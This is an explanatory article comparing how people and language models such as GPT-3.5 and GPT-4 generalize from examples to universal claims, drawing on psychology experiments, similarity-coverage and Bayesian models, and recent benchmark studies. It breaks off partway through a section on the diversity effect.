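# Do language models generalize from examples to universal claims the way humans do?

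## What does it mean to reason from examples to "all"?

Suppose that robins and sparrows both have sesamoid bones, the small bones that sit inside tendons. Do all birds have them? Most people lean towards yes, and how strongly depends on which birds they heard about and how broad the conclusion is. Psychologists have measured these effects since the 1970s. Since 2021, researchers have given the same problems to large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word and can therefore answer questions in ordinary sentences. Comparing the two sets of answers requires some vocabulary and some idea of how people answer and why.

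Induction is reasoning from known cases to unknown ones. Deduction draws out what the information already contains. For example, if all birds have sesamoid bones, then robins do. An inductive conclusion goes beyond the data and is at best likely, as Kemp and Tenenbaum explain in *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning* (2009). David Hume argued in 1748 that no method of induction could be shown to be valid. Heit notes in *Properties of inductive reasoning* (2000), a review of 25 years of experiments, that psychologists have mostly left Hume's problem alone and have instead studied how people reason inductively, which people turn out to do very systematically.

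### Premises, conclusions and blank properties

An inductive argument has one or more premises about some cases and a conclusion about other cases or all cases. The premises support the conclusion without proving it. "Robins have sesamoid bones, therefore all birds do" is a general argument, because its conclusion covers a whole category that includes robins. "Robins have sesamoid bones, therefore geese do" is a specific argument, because robins and geese are categories at the same level. These two arguments can be written as robin → bird and robin → goose. An argument's strength is how likely a person judges the conclusion to be, assuming the premises are true.

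How far people generalize depends on the property as much as on the animals. In a 1983 study that Heit describes, people who heard about one obese member of an imaginary tribe, the Barratos, were unwilling to conclude much about the other members. But when they heard that one sample of an imaginary substance, "floridium", conducted electricity, they generalized to most or all floridium. In another study, people extended an unfamiliar fact about livers more readily from chickens to hawks than from tigers to hawks. They extended a fact about feeding at night more readily from tigers, since tigers and hawks both hunt.

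To keep such knowledge out of the judgment, experimenters use blank properties, which are unfamiliar ("has enzyme X132") or unnamed ("has property P"), so that people have to rely on the categories. This works imperfectly. In Kemp and Tenenbaum's example, fly → bee brings biological kinship to mind and flower → bee brings feeding to mind, although both mention only "property P". Heit also points out that experiments that never vary the property test only part of what people can do.

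When the property is kept blank, a fairly stable set of effects appears. The examples below come from *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023), which took the effects from *Category-based induction* (Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, 1990), the paper that set the pattern for most later work. In each row, the theory predicts that people will find the left-hand argument stronger.

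| Effect | Stronger | Weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | robin, bluejay → sparrow | robin, bluejay → goose |
| Typicality | robin → bird | penguin → bird |
| Specificity of the conclusion | bluejay, falcon → bird | bluejay, falcon → animal |
| Premise monotonicity | sparrow, eagle, hawk → bird | sparrow, eagle → bird |
| Diversity | hippo, hamster → mammal | hippo, rhino → mammal |
| Premise non-monotonicity | fly → bee | fly, orangutan → bee |
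| Asymmetry | mouse → bat | bat → mouse |
| Inclusion fallacy | robin → bird | robin → ostrich |

Two rows describe opposite effects. One more positive example strengthens an argument in premise monotonicity and weakens it in premise non-monotonicity. Both effects happen, under different conditions, and a good theory should distinguish the two cases.

The last row shows a logical mistake. If all birds have the property, then ostriches have it, so "ostriches have it" can't be less likely than "all birds have it". People who rate robin → bird above robin → ostrich are giving more weight to how unusual ostriches are than to logic.

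### "All", "most", and neither

"All birds have sesamoid bones" is a universal claim, a statement about every member of a category, so a single bird without them makes it false. "Most birds have sesamoid bones" can still be true if a minority of birds lack them.

"Birds fly" is a generic, a statement about a kind without "all", "most" or "some", and people who know about penguins still accept it. Counting cases doesn't settle whether a generic is acceptable. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds right even though drakes don't lay eggs and fewer than half of all ducks do. Two quantities help describe such judgments: prevalence, or how common a property is within the kind, and cue validity, or how strongly having the property indicates membership of the kind.

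Two problems with generics are relevant to models as well as people. First, some people go from accepting "ducks lay eggs" to accepting "all ducks lay eggs", an error that psychologists call generic overgeneralization. Second, a generic can act as a rule with exceptions, and reasoning with such rules is called default reasoning. For example, a sensible person who knows only that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

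Researchers often write the conclusion of a general argument as "birds have property P". Read as a generic, this is a much weaker claim than "all birds have property P", and someone could reasonably find it very likely while expecting exceptions. Han and colleagues used the unambiguous wording "All mammals have property P" in their questions to people and models, though some readers may still have allowed for exceptions.

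### Collecting the judgments

Han and colleagues used two methods with people. In the first, participants saw two arguments side by side and were told to treat the premises as facts. They then rated which argument was stronger on a six-point scale from "A is much stronger" to "B is much stronger". The scale had no midpoint, so they had to favor one argument. The researchers wrote 792 pairs about mammals, birds and vehicles, and each participant judged 66. The analysis included the 110 people who passed simple attention checks.

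In the second method, 610 people rated a total of 1,168 arguments one at a time, using a slider from 0 to 100 to show how likely the claim was. Choosing between arguments isolates one effect at a time, while ratings allow several effects to act at once, as they do outside the laboratory. For example, the premises of "flamingo, albatross → bird" are varied, which should strengthen the argument, but also untypical, which should weaken it.

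Other researchers have asked people to rank a set of arguments or to estimate what proportion of another species would catch a disease. Researchers studying infants have watched what a child tries to do with a new toy. Heit warns that psychologists have generally assumed these tasks measure the same underlying reasoning, and that nobody has documented every effect in every task.

An experimenter can give a language model the human instructions almost word for word and read the reply. Han and colleagues asked GPT-4, the newer of the two OpenAI models in their study, for a letter from A to F instead of a mark on the scale. They set the "temperature", which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero and asked each question once per version of the prompt, because the ratings hardly varied even at a higher setting. This makes the results awkward to compare, since each argument has a spread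 of ratings from different people but, in effect, only one from GPT-4.

The older model, GPT-3.5, allowed a third method because OpenAI's interface also reported the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Han and colleagues numbered the six options, multiplied each number by the probability of its letter, and added the results. This score is finer-grained than a single letter, but it can be misleading. For example, a hypothetical model that put 0.6 on option 1 and 0.4 on option 6 would score 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.0, which looks like an answer near the middle of the scale even though all the probability is on the two extremes. The method also works only if the company makes the probabilities available.

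With both methods, the model's answers depend on how the prompt is phrased. Han and colleagues counted 288 prompts they could build from their components, tried a handful that looked promising, and reported GPT-4's results under the best one. That prompt described the model as an expert and had it write out its reasoning before answering. Their human participants got a single set of instructions that did neither. The order of the arguments also matters. GPT-3.5's answers depended so heavily on which argument came first that the model had looked considerably more human in the researchers' earlier study, which presented both orders.

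A fourth kind of question doesn't use the word "all". In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tell a model that a computer program has produced, say, 64 and 96, and ask a yes-or-no question about whether the program will also produce 49. After asking about every number up to 100, they compare the model's yes answers with candidate rules, such as "even" or "divisible by 8", to see which fits best. The model never has to state a rule, and may not be using one.

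### Similarity and coverage

Osherson and colleagues explained their effects with the similarity-coverage model. It has two ingredients. One is how similar the premises are to the conclusion. The other is how well the premises cover the smallest natural category that takes in everything the argument mentions. For robin → goose that category is birds; for fly, orangutan → bee it is animals. Argument strength is a weighted average of the two:

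strength = a × similarity + (1 − a) × coverage

where *a* lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from person to person. When there are several premises, the similarity term uses only the one most similar to the conclusion. Coverage works the same way, for every member of the category in turn. Take a member, find its similarity to the nearest premise, and average these best matches over the whole category. For a general argument both terms come to the same thing, since the conclusion is the category, and so strength is simply coverage.

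Suppose, for example, that the category contains four animals with these invented similarities, on a scale from 0 to 1: cat and lion 0.8, cat and giraffe 0.3, cat and mouse 0.5, lion and giraffe 0.4, lion and mouse 0.3, giraffe and mouse 0.2. Every animal has similarity 1 to itself. Each row below gives one set of premises, the best match for each animal, and the average.

| Premises | cat | lion | giraffe | mouse | Coverage |
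|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| giraffe | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.475 |
| cat, lion | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| cat, giraffe | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.825 |

Cat is a stronger single premise than giraffe because cats resemble the rest of this small category more than giraffes do, which is the typicality effect. Adding either lion or giraffe to cat raises coverage, which is premise monotonicity. Giraffe is the weakest of the four premises alone but the best one to add to cat, because cat already nearly covers lion. This is the diversity effect, the tendency to judge an argument stronger when its premises differ more from one another. It also illustrates Heit's point about the human data that individually weak cases can make a strong set.

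Specific arguments also use the similarity term. If the two terms have equal weight, cat → lion scores (0.8 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.725 and cat → giraffe scores (0.3 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.475, so the argument is stronger when the animals are more similar, as expected. Cat → mouse scores 0.575, but mouse → cat scores only 0.5, because a mouse covers the category less well than a cat does. This difference in coverage produces the asymmetry effect even though the similarity measure is symmetrical.

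The model also reproduces this mistake. It assigns a strength of 0.65 to the inference from cat to all four animals, but only 0.475 to the inference from cat to giraffe alone, although "all four" includes the giraffe. The ordering is the same for any weight *a* above zero. A theory of how people reason should predict this mistake, since people make it. But the strengths can't all be probabilities, so the formula is incoherent here as a guide to what is likely.

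In the coverage account, an extra premise can weaken an argument only by changing the category. As long as the category stays fixed, another premise can improve an animal's best match or leave it unchanged, so the average never drops. Adding an orangutan to fly → bee widens the category from insects to animals, and a fly and an orangutan cover most animals poorly. But Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a human result that this mechanism can't explain. People find "all animals have the property" less convincing after hearing about polar bears, brown bears and grizzly bears than after hearing about brown bears alone, even though the category is animals in both cases and three bears cover it at least as well as one.

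The similarity-coverage model also doesn't take into account which property is being generalized. It would make the same prediction for the Barratos' obesity as for their skin colour, even though people in the 1983 study generalized skin colour far more readily. This hardly matters for blank properties.

In 1993, Steven Sloman proposed a rival model that uses neither categories nor coverage. His feature-based model is a small neural network in which each animal is a list of features. A premise such as "cats have property P" strengthens the links between the features of cats and the property, and the argument's strength is how strongly the conclusion's features then activate the property. Varied premises strengthen more links than near-duplicates do, so the model produces a diversity effect without measuring coverage. Heit compares the two models on a pair of deductively valid arguments, "animals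 have P, therefore mammals do" and "animals have P, therefore reptiles do." People find the first stronger. The feature-based model predicts this because mammals share more features with people's idea of an animal, whereas the similarity-coverage model rates both arguments as perfect. However, the feature-based model misses part of the typicality effect. When the conclusion is specific, a typical premise should help even if it shares no more features with the conclusion than an untypical one does, but Sloman's model gives it no such advantage.

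### Belief revision

Researchers in another tradition first work out what a reasoner ought to conclude, then check whether people come close. They treat the premises as evidence and use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to calculate how that evidence should change belief. The reasoner has several hypotheses about which animals have the property, and gives each a prior probability before seeing any evidence. The updated, or posterior, probability of each hypothesis is its prior multiplied by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true), rescaled so that the posteriors add up to 1.

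Heit, who proposed a model of this kind in 1998, works through the argument "cows can get disease X, therefore sheep can". From experience with other properties of animals, a person might give a 70% probability to the disease affecting both cows and sheep, 5% to cows only, 5% to sheep only and 20% to neither. The initial belief that sheep can get the disease is therefore 75%. Learning that cows can get it rules out "sheep only" and "neither", leaving "both" and "cows only", which together had 75%. Rescaling these two to total 100% gives "both" a probability of 0.70 / 0.75, so belief that sheep can get the disease rises from 75% to 93%.

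By the definition used here, the strength of that argument is 93%, not the gain of 18 points. But a person asked "how good a reason is this?" might judge it by the gain. The distinction matters much less with blank properties, since nobody starts with a particular opinion about property P.

Kemp and Tenenbaum apply the same idea to a category of four animals: cheetahs, lions, gorillas and monkeys. Any combination of them might have a given property, which makes 16 possible patterns. The prior favours patterns in which cheetahs and lions either both have the property or both lack it, and likewise for gorillas and monkeys. The pattern "all four" has a prior probability of 0.20. These are the only mammals in the example, so "all mammals have the property" means exactly this pattern, and changes in its probability show how the Bayesian account handles a universal claim.

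Learning that cheetahs have the property eliminates the eight patterns without cheetahs, which held half of the total probability, so the probability of "all four" doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. If the second example is lions, the remaining patterns held 0.38 of the prior probability, and "all four" rises to 0.20 / 0.38, or about 0.53. If the second example is gorillas instead, the remaining patterns held only 0.31, and "all four" rises to about 0.65. This calculation also produces the diversity effect, but without using coverage or shared features. Gorillas raise the probability more because they rule out the most plausible alternative, that only cheetahs and lions have the property, while lions are consistent with it.

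A negative example has a much stronger effect than a positive one. If cheetahs have the property and monkeys lack it, the probability that all four animals have it drops to zero. The probability is still 0.68 for lions and 0.32 for gorillas. The counterexample rightly rules out the universal claim while leaving much of the expectation about the other animals intact.

The Bayesian reasoner also can't commit the inclusion fallacy. Any probability assigned to "all four" also counts towards lions, so the probability for lions is never lower. After cheetahs alone, for example, it is 0.76 for lions and 0.40 for all four. The similarity-coverage model serves a different purpose, since it reproduces a human error, while the Bayesian model is used as a standard of correctness by which it counts as an error.

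A Bayesian model's knowledge is all in its prior, and Kemp and Tenenbaum's main contribution was to build priors that suit different kinds of property. Their model for anatomy and physiology predicts that an enzyme found in cheetahs is most likely to be shared by lions, because the two are closely related. If the property is an ideal weekly intake of sodium, which varies with body weight, the most likely animals are gazelles. They are giraffes if the property is being heavy enough to set off a pit trap, and hyenas if it is a disease that passes along the food chain. A single measure of similarity could not give all four answers, but the same Bayesian calculation does with a different prior for each.

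### How the examples came to be there

So far the likelihood has been 1 if a hypothesis fits the examples and 0 if it doesn't. That is right under weak sampling, where somebody picks the animals without regard to the property and then checks whether each has it. Under strong sampling, the examples come from the true category, as when a teacher explaining a word points only at things the word applies to. Changing the sampling assumption can completely change the conclusion.

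The computer program described earlier produces numbers up to 100 according to a hidden rule. Padmanabhan and colleagues use two possible rules as their illustration, "powers of 2" and "even numbers". There are 7 powers of 2 in that range (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and 50 even numbers. Suppose the program prints 2, which both rules allow. If it draws at random from the numbers its rule allows, it would print 2 one time in 7 under "powers of 2" and one time in 50 under "even numbers". The evidence therefore favours "powers of 2" by 50 to 7, or about 7 to 1.

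Now the program prints 16 and 4 as well. Each draw multiplies the odds by the same factor, so they become (50/7)³, about 364 to 1. In general, if a hypothesis allows *h* possibilities, the likelihood of *n* examples that fit it is

(1/h)ⁿ

and the advantage of the narrower hypothesis grows exponentially with the number of examples. This is the size principle. The intuition behind it is that three powers of 2 in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the program were printing just any even numbers.

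The number 12 is even but not a power of 2. If "all even numbers" and "all powers of 2" are the only candidate rules and start out equally plausible, the probability that 12 belongs is about 12% after the first example and about 0.3% after the third. The two additional examples make "all even numbers" far less believable, even though both are even numbers. Under weak sampling, the probability would stay at 50% because both rules fit 2, 16 and 4 with likelihood 1.

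The starting odds also matter. Someone who initially thought "even" ten times as plausible as "powers of 2" would still prefer "even" by 10 to 7 after the first example, but would favor "powers of 2" by about 36 to 1 after the third.

This supplies the explanation that the similarity-coverage model lacked for the bears. If all animals had the property, and someone drew three examples from the animals that have it, drawing three bears would be unlikely. "All bears" explains the examples better, so the probability of "all animals" can drop. That drop could never occur under weak sampling, where positive examples only rule out hypotheses that don't fit them. "All animals" fits every example, so its probability can only rise or stay the same. Premise monotonicity is therefore correct under weak sampling, while premise non-monotonicity can be correct when the examples are drawn from the animals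 that have the property. A system that always treats more examples as better is reasoning as though sampling were always weak, which isn't bad reasoning in general.

People seem to be somewhere in between. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when the task made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but they didn't follow it consistently. In most of the classic experiments, the experimenters didn't tell participants where the premises came from, so participants who read about a robin and a sparrow could assume that the experimenter had chosen those birds for a reason.

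### What "as humans do" can mean

The claim that language models generalize as humans do can mean at least four things, and it could be true of a model in some of these senses but not others.

A model can be said to generalize as humans do if it shows the same effects, such as finding varied premises more convincing than similar ones. This is the most common test, and it is fairly lenient because it checks the direction of a preference but not its size. For most effects, Han and colleagues also used the similarity-coverage model to select the 24 argument pairs per domain with the largest predicted difference, which gave the effects a good chance of appearing. Even so, their human participants didn't reliably show the diversity effect, asymmetry or the inclusion fallacy, so a model that showed all three would have matched the textbook account of human reasoning better than it matched the participants.

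Under a stricter reading, the model's ratings must match people's item by item. If people put one argument at 70 and another at 40, the model should order them the same way, and this should hold across hundreds of arguments. The usual measure is a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Groups of people agree with each other less closely than one might expect. When Han and colleagues gave new participants 36 arguments from the 1990 study, the new ordering correlated with the old one at 0.65, though the studies were three decades apart and the first used rankings while the second used ratings. A model that reached 0.65 against either group would agree with it about as well as the two groups agreed with each other. A model can also correlate highly with people while missing an effect, if only a few of the arguments depend on it.

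Generalizing the way humans do can also mean making the same errors, so a model that resembles people will sometimes be wrong. The inclusion fallacy is the clearest example. A psychologist who wants a simulated participant should want the model to commit it, but anyone who wants to know whether ostriches have the property should hope it doesn't. The same conflict arises over accepting "all ducks lay eggs". Han and colleagues tested for the inclusion fallacy for the sake of completeness, but doubted that it was a suitable target for an AI system.

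The most demanding sense is that the model and the person reach their answers by the same process. Matching answers are weak evidence for this, because three different calculations described above all produce the diversity effect: averaging best matches over a category, linking features to a property, and eliminating rival hypotheses. A language model could use a fourth, and people a fifth. Kemp and Tenenbaum expect their theory's probabilities to approximate human judgments, but they don't claim that it describes the mechanism, since with 50 species it would require summing over 2⁵⁰ patterns, more than a quadrillion, which nobody does when making such a judgment.

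## Do models respond to similarity and typicality as people do?

Similarity and typicality were among the first influences on inductive judgment that psychologists measured. In *Inductive judgments about natural categories* (1975), Rips reported three experiments with 404 undergraduates. The students imagined a small island where every member of one species, such as rabbits, had a new contagious disease. They estimated what proportion of each other species, such as dogs or bears, would have it too.

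Students gave higher estimates when the two species were similar, so they thought dogs more likely than bears to share the rabbits' disease. They also gave higher estimates when the infected species was typical, so they thought a disease of bluejays would probably affect more of the other birds than a disease of geese would. Because a typical bird resembles many other birds, similarity alone might have explained this typicality effect. According to Heit, the study used multiple regression, which estimates what each influence contributes while holding the other fixed, and both contributed. The typicality of the species being judged made no difference, since people were as willing to draw a conclusion about geese as about bluejays. Later studies of adults and young children found the same.

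Rips suggested that people who know little about a new property assume it follows the pattern of properties they know better. A bluejay shares many familiar properties with other birds, so people would infer that other birds probably share its disease too.

Children as young as four respond to similarity, and not only to similarity in appearance. In experiments that Heit describes, young children extended unfamiliar facts about a blackbird's insides to a flamingo more readily than to a bat, even though a blackbird looks more like a bat.

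Osherson and colleagues added asymmetry, conclusion specificity and the inclusion fallacy in 1990. The island results would lead one to expect asymmetry. If a typical premise helps and a typical conclusion doesn't, then an argument from mice to bats should seem stronger than one from bats to mice, because mice are the more typical mammals. Similarly, when children up to the age of six hear that a person has a spleen, they tend to conclude that dogs have one, but they are much less willing to go from dogs to people. Heit takes this to mean that young children treat humans as very typical animals.

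A claim can't be more likely than something that follows from it. People follow this rule in the specificity effect, when they find bluejay, falcon → bird stronger than bluejay, falcon → animal, but break it in the inclusion fallacy, when they rate robin → bird above robin → ostrich. A model that matched people would have to show both effects.

### Early language models

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, studied language models such as BERT and GPT-2, which predate today's chatbots and fill in or continue text. They therefore measured the probability a model assigned to a conclusion straight after a premise, instead of asking it for ratings. For robin → bird, the score was the log probability of "All birds can dax" following "Robins can dax", where "dax" is a made-up verb. They scored 12,180 pairs of sentences this way, using 565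 items from ten categories, such as birds, tools and furniture.

A model may score highly because it repeats "can dax", which it has just processed, rather than because it has generalized from robins to birds. To check, the researchers measured the probability of conclusions about the wrong category, such as fruits, and the effect of scrambling the words of the premise. These two controls accounted for 43% of the variation in the original scores. After the researchers subtracted their influence, the scores had correlations between 0.27 and 0.45 with people's typicality ratings, depending on the model. Larger models did no better. The comparison was indirect because the ratings came from a 1975 study in which people judged how good an example of its category each item was, not how strong an argument about it would be.

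GPT-3 could be given the task in words. In *Human-like property induction is a challenge for large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2022) found that it resembled people on some effects, especially those that depend mainly on similarity, but differed on those that require more theoretical understanding. They attributed the differences to GPT-3's reasoning, not its knowledge of the categories, and thought a larger model was unlikely to change the pattern. In their next study, GPT-4 did much better, although size may not be the reason.

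### Choosing between two arguments

Han and colleagues, whose methods the previous section introduced, tested eleven effects in their first experiment, counting the general and specific versions of monotonicity, diversity and non-monotonicity separately. Each effect had 24 pairs of arguments in each domain (mammals, birds and vehicles), and about nine participants judged each pair.

For similarity, typicality, asymmetry and the inclusion fallacy, the researchers kept only items that scored well above or below average in published ratings, then used the similarity-coverage model to select pairs. The ratings didn't compare items across domains, so the researchers couldn't use the model for specificity and picked those pairs at random.

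To decide whether an effect had appeared, they counted how often the preference went the predicted way, ignoring its strength. They then tested whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced that count. A model that gives 24 answers passes this test at the usual 5% level if at least 18 fall on the same side. The table lists the domains in which each model, and the participants, reliably favored the argument the theory predicts is stronger.

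| Effect | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, chat version | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | none | vehicles | all three | all three |
| Typicality | none | vehicles | all three | all three |
| Specificity of the conclusion | none | all three | all three | all three |
| Asymmetry | none | none | none | birds |
| Inclusion fallacy | none | mammals, birds | none (reversed for birds) | vehicles |

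In every domain tested, GPT-4 responded to similarity, typicality and specificity as people did. Its stated reasons were often sensible. For example, it chose the inference from robins to birds over the one from penguins to birds, on the grounds that robins are more representative of birds.

The asymmetry results are harder to interpret because the participants showed the effect clearly only for birds, though their result for vehicles just missed the cutoff. GPT-4 showed no reliable preference in any category, which differs from the participants' result for birds but matches their result for mammals.

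The inclusion fallacy is a textbook human error, but GPT-4 reliably avoided it for birds, choosing the conclusion about a single species over the one about all birds. The chat version of GPT-3.5 committed it for mammals and birds, the two domains in which the participants didn't reliably do so.

Someone who prefers robin → bird to robin → ostrich isn't necessarily being illogical. Han and colleagues asked which facts gave "a better reason for believing the claim", and people could take that to mean how much the facts change the claim's probability. Suppose that learning about robins raises the probability that all birds have the property from 20% to 40%, and the probability that ostriches have it from 50% to 60%. The claim about ostriches is still more likely to be true, but the probability of the claim about all birds has risen more. The preference is a definite fallacy only if the person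 is judging how likely each conclusion is.

GPT-3.5 showed none of the five effects, apparently because it often responded to the order of the arguments instead of their content. Han and colleagues printed one sample answer for each of the eleven effects. The textbook's stronger argument always came first, and GPT-3.5 chose the first argument nine of the eleven times. Its explanations cast doubt on whether those choices reflect good reasoning. In the robin and penguin example, it chose robins but then explained that penguins provide stronger evidence.

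Even so, a preference for whichever argument comes first can hide a weak sensitivity to content. For example, suppose a hypothetical model compares two arguments on a scale from 1 (the first is much stronger) to 6 (the second is much stronger), with a midpoint of 3.5. It scores a pair at 2.0 when the better argument comes first and at 2.5 when the better argument comes second. Both scores favor the first argument, so if each pair appears once, in a random order, the model picks the better argument about half the time. But it leans 1.5 points towards the better argument in one order and only 1 point away from it in the other. Averaging the two orders leaves a preference of 0.25 points for the better argument.

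The team's earlier study used both orders, which is how it could find similarity, typicality and specificity effects in GPT-3.5. When someone asks GPT-3.5 a question only once, the order still affects the answer.

The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may also be partly due to whether the model gave its reasons before or after its choice. In the printed samples, GPT-4 reasons before choosing, while GPT-3.5 chooses and then justifies the choice.

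### Rating one argument at a time

The second experiment was a harder test because its 1,168 arguments ranged from weak to strong. For each domain, Han and colleagues generated 100 two-premise arguments with a general conclusion, such as "all mammals", and 100 with a specific one. They then split these into single-premise arguments, so canary, seagull → stork also yielded canary → stork and seagull → stork. Each participant rated 42 arguments from one domain, all with the same kind of conclusion.

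For comparison, the researchers also calculated each argument's strength with the similarity-coverage model, using human similarity ratings. Psychologists designed that model for this kind of argument, so predicting people's ratings as well as it does would be a good result for a general-purpose system.

On specific arguments, GPT-4 matched people's judgments almost as well as the similarity-coverage model did. The similarity-coverage model was closer on mammals and birds and GPT-4 was closer on vehicles, but the differences were fairly small.

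For general arguments with two premises, participants disagreed so much that the researchers did not interpret differences between models. Human ratings of general arguments with one premise were consistent enough to use. GPT-4 matched these ratings better than the similarity-coverage model did for birds, but worse for vehicles and mammals, and its mammal ratings were uncorrelated with people's. GPT-3.5's ratings were closer to people's than GPT-4's were, even though GPT-3.5 had done very badly in the first experiment.

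The failure on mammals is surprising because these arguments test little besides typicality. The conclusion is always "all mammals", so only the premise can make one argument stronger than another. GPT-4 had reliably favored the more typical mammal in the first experiment, but there it wrote out its reasoning before choosing between two animals that differed sharply in typicality. In the second experiment, it gave a number immediately, for one animal at a time. The mammal result also rests on only 24 arguments, one for each mammal, so it is weaker evidence than the size of the whole experiment might suggest.

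To test whether GPT-4 lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it, Han and colleagues asked both models to rate the similarity of pairs of items from 0 to 20. GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at above 0.6 in all three domains, and GPT-3.5's at above 0.4. The researchers then put each model's ratings into the similarity-coverage formula, weighting similarity and coverage equally, and compared the results with the argument strengths the model had stated directly. If the formula's results are closer to people's judgments than its stated strengths are, the model can report similarities that it doesn't fully use when it judges arguments.

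For GPT-3.5, the formula improved agreement with people on four of the six sets of specific arguments and worsened it on none. For GPT-4, it improved agreement on three sets and worsened it on two, which is no clear gain, but it improved agreement on single-premise general arguments about both mammals and birds. The similarities GPT-4 reported put the 24 mammal arguments in a more human order than its own ratings of the arguments did, so ignorance about mammals is unlikely to explain why those ratings differed from people's. But the similarity ratings are also answers to a prompt, so the test compares two kinds of answer and doesn't show what happens inside the model.

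### Does training discourage the leap to "all"?

Han and colleagues hadn't expected GPT-3.5 to beat GPT-4, and offered an explanation after the fact. GPT-4 had undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to steer its later ones. The researchers believed that the main version of GPT-3.5 they tested had not. This training is partly meant to stop models from making things up, and they hypothesized that it also makes models reluctant to infer "all mammals have property P" from "dogs have property P", since that conclusion goes well beyond the evidence.

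Some of their other results fit this. Almost a quarter of the responses that the chat version of GPT-3.5 gave to general arguments mentioned neutrality or described the answer as difficult to determine. Agreement with people on single-premise general arguments also declined across the series of OpenAI models the researchers tested.

But caution alone can't explain a correlation of zero. The correlation compares how the model and people order the arguments, so taking 20 points off every rating wouldn't change it. The caution would also have to remove the differences between arguments, for instance by making the model answer 50 whether the premise is about dogs or hedgehogs. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why GPT-4 did well on birds, since "all birds" goes beyond one species just as "all mammals" does. A proper test would compare the same model with and without the training, because these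 models may differ in many other ways.

A model can disagree with people without reasoning badly. It is sensible to doubt that one species tells you much about all mammals, though less sensible to treat every species as equally good evidence, if GPT-4 did that. Han and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text about animals, so experts might be a fairer comparison than the study's participants, who may have known little about birds.

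### Similar in what way?

A model can do well on blank properties by relying on overall similarity. People, however, change what counts as similar to suit the property. For example, they think "poodles can bite through wire" is better evidence than "Dobermanns can bite through wire" that German shepherds can too. Dobermanns are more like German shepherds, but if even a poodle can do it, a German shepherd surely can. GPT-4 chose the Dobermann as the better evidence. Han and colleagues tested GPT-4 on four arguments of this kind, in which the property should override overall similarity, and it relied on overall similarity every time.

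GPT-4's judgments didn't depend only on similarity, though. It rated the inference from bananas to monkeys stronger than the one from mice to monkeys, because monkeys eat bananas. It also rated the inference from carrots to rabbits stronger than the reverse, because an animal can take in something from its food. People make the same choices. All of these results are single answers to single prompts, which the researchers describe as little more than anecdotal, but they suggest that agreement on blank properties may not carry over to named ones.

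### Agreement in newer models

The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results date from 2023 and may not hold for current models. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader comparison. It tests 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 experiments from 100 published papers on commonsense reasoning. The experiments cover topics such as judging blame, guessing what other people know and predicting how objects will move.

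The researchers used AI agents to convert each experiment into a file in a common format, and people checked the result against the original. Each file generates both a web page for human participants and a prompt for a model, so people and models get closely matched instructions and response options. Each model answered every question ten times. For each experiment, the researchers calculated R², the square of the correlation between the model's average answers and people's, and then averaged R² across experiments.

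Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest R² on the text-only experiments, 0.59. Random answers scored 0.07. The researchers estimated a human reference of 0.93 from how closely random halves of the participants agreed. Among models with published weights, larger ones agreed with people more closely, but newer ones had no reliable advantage on text when the researchers controlled for size. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.52 and the later GPT-5.2 scored 0.51.

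Unreliable human data doesn't seem to explain the gap. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with new participants, whose averages matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84. Gemini's mean R² on the same experiments was 0.62.

The researchers also did not find that models diverged from people by outperforming them. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the researchers had deliberately chosen experiments in which people do nearly as well as possible. That leaves few chances to observe cases like the inclusion fallacy, where a model that reasons more logically responds less like a person.

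Averages this broad are weak evidence about any one kind of reasoning. Within a single topic, the same model could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and barely at all in another. None of the experiments that Wu and colleagues describe individually involves extending a property from some animals to others, and the closest is a number game. A good overall score therefore wouldn't show that a model judges robin → bird as people do. Han and colleagues released both of their datasets for use with later models, so the human judgments needed to check this directly are public.

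## Do models find varied examples more convincing?

In their 1990 experiments on the diversity effect, Osherson and colleagues found, for example, that people more readily believed that all mammals need vitamin K for the liver to work if told that hippos and hamsters do than if told that hippos and rhinos do. The effect also occurs when the conclusion is about a single species. People are more convinced that rabbits have a property if lions and giraffes have it than if lions and tigers do, even though giraffes are nothing like rabbits. Heit and Hahn (1999), in *Diversity-Based Reasoning in Children Age 5 to 8*, explain that a property of lions and tigers might belong only to cats, whereas it seems safe to infer that a property of lions and giraffes extends to a broad range of animals.

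People also look for variety when they can choose the evidence. In another study that Heit and Hahn describe, American students heard that lions had some property and had to decide whether all mammals had it. They could first check one more animal, and they consistently preferred a dissimilar one, such as goats, to a similar one, such as leopards.

### Why variety should count

The calculation with cheetahs, lions and gorillas gave one case in which people are right to do this. The general argument is:

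1. Before seeing any examples, a reasonable person allows that the property might belong only to some natural subgroup, such as dogs and their relatives.
2. Similar examples often fall into the same subgroup, and very different ones rarely do. A varied set therefore rules out more of these narrow possibilities.
3. "All mammals have it" fits every mammal that turns out to have the property. When a narrow possibility drops out, "all mammals" therefore becomes more probable.

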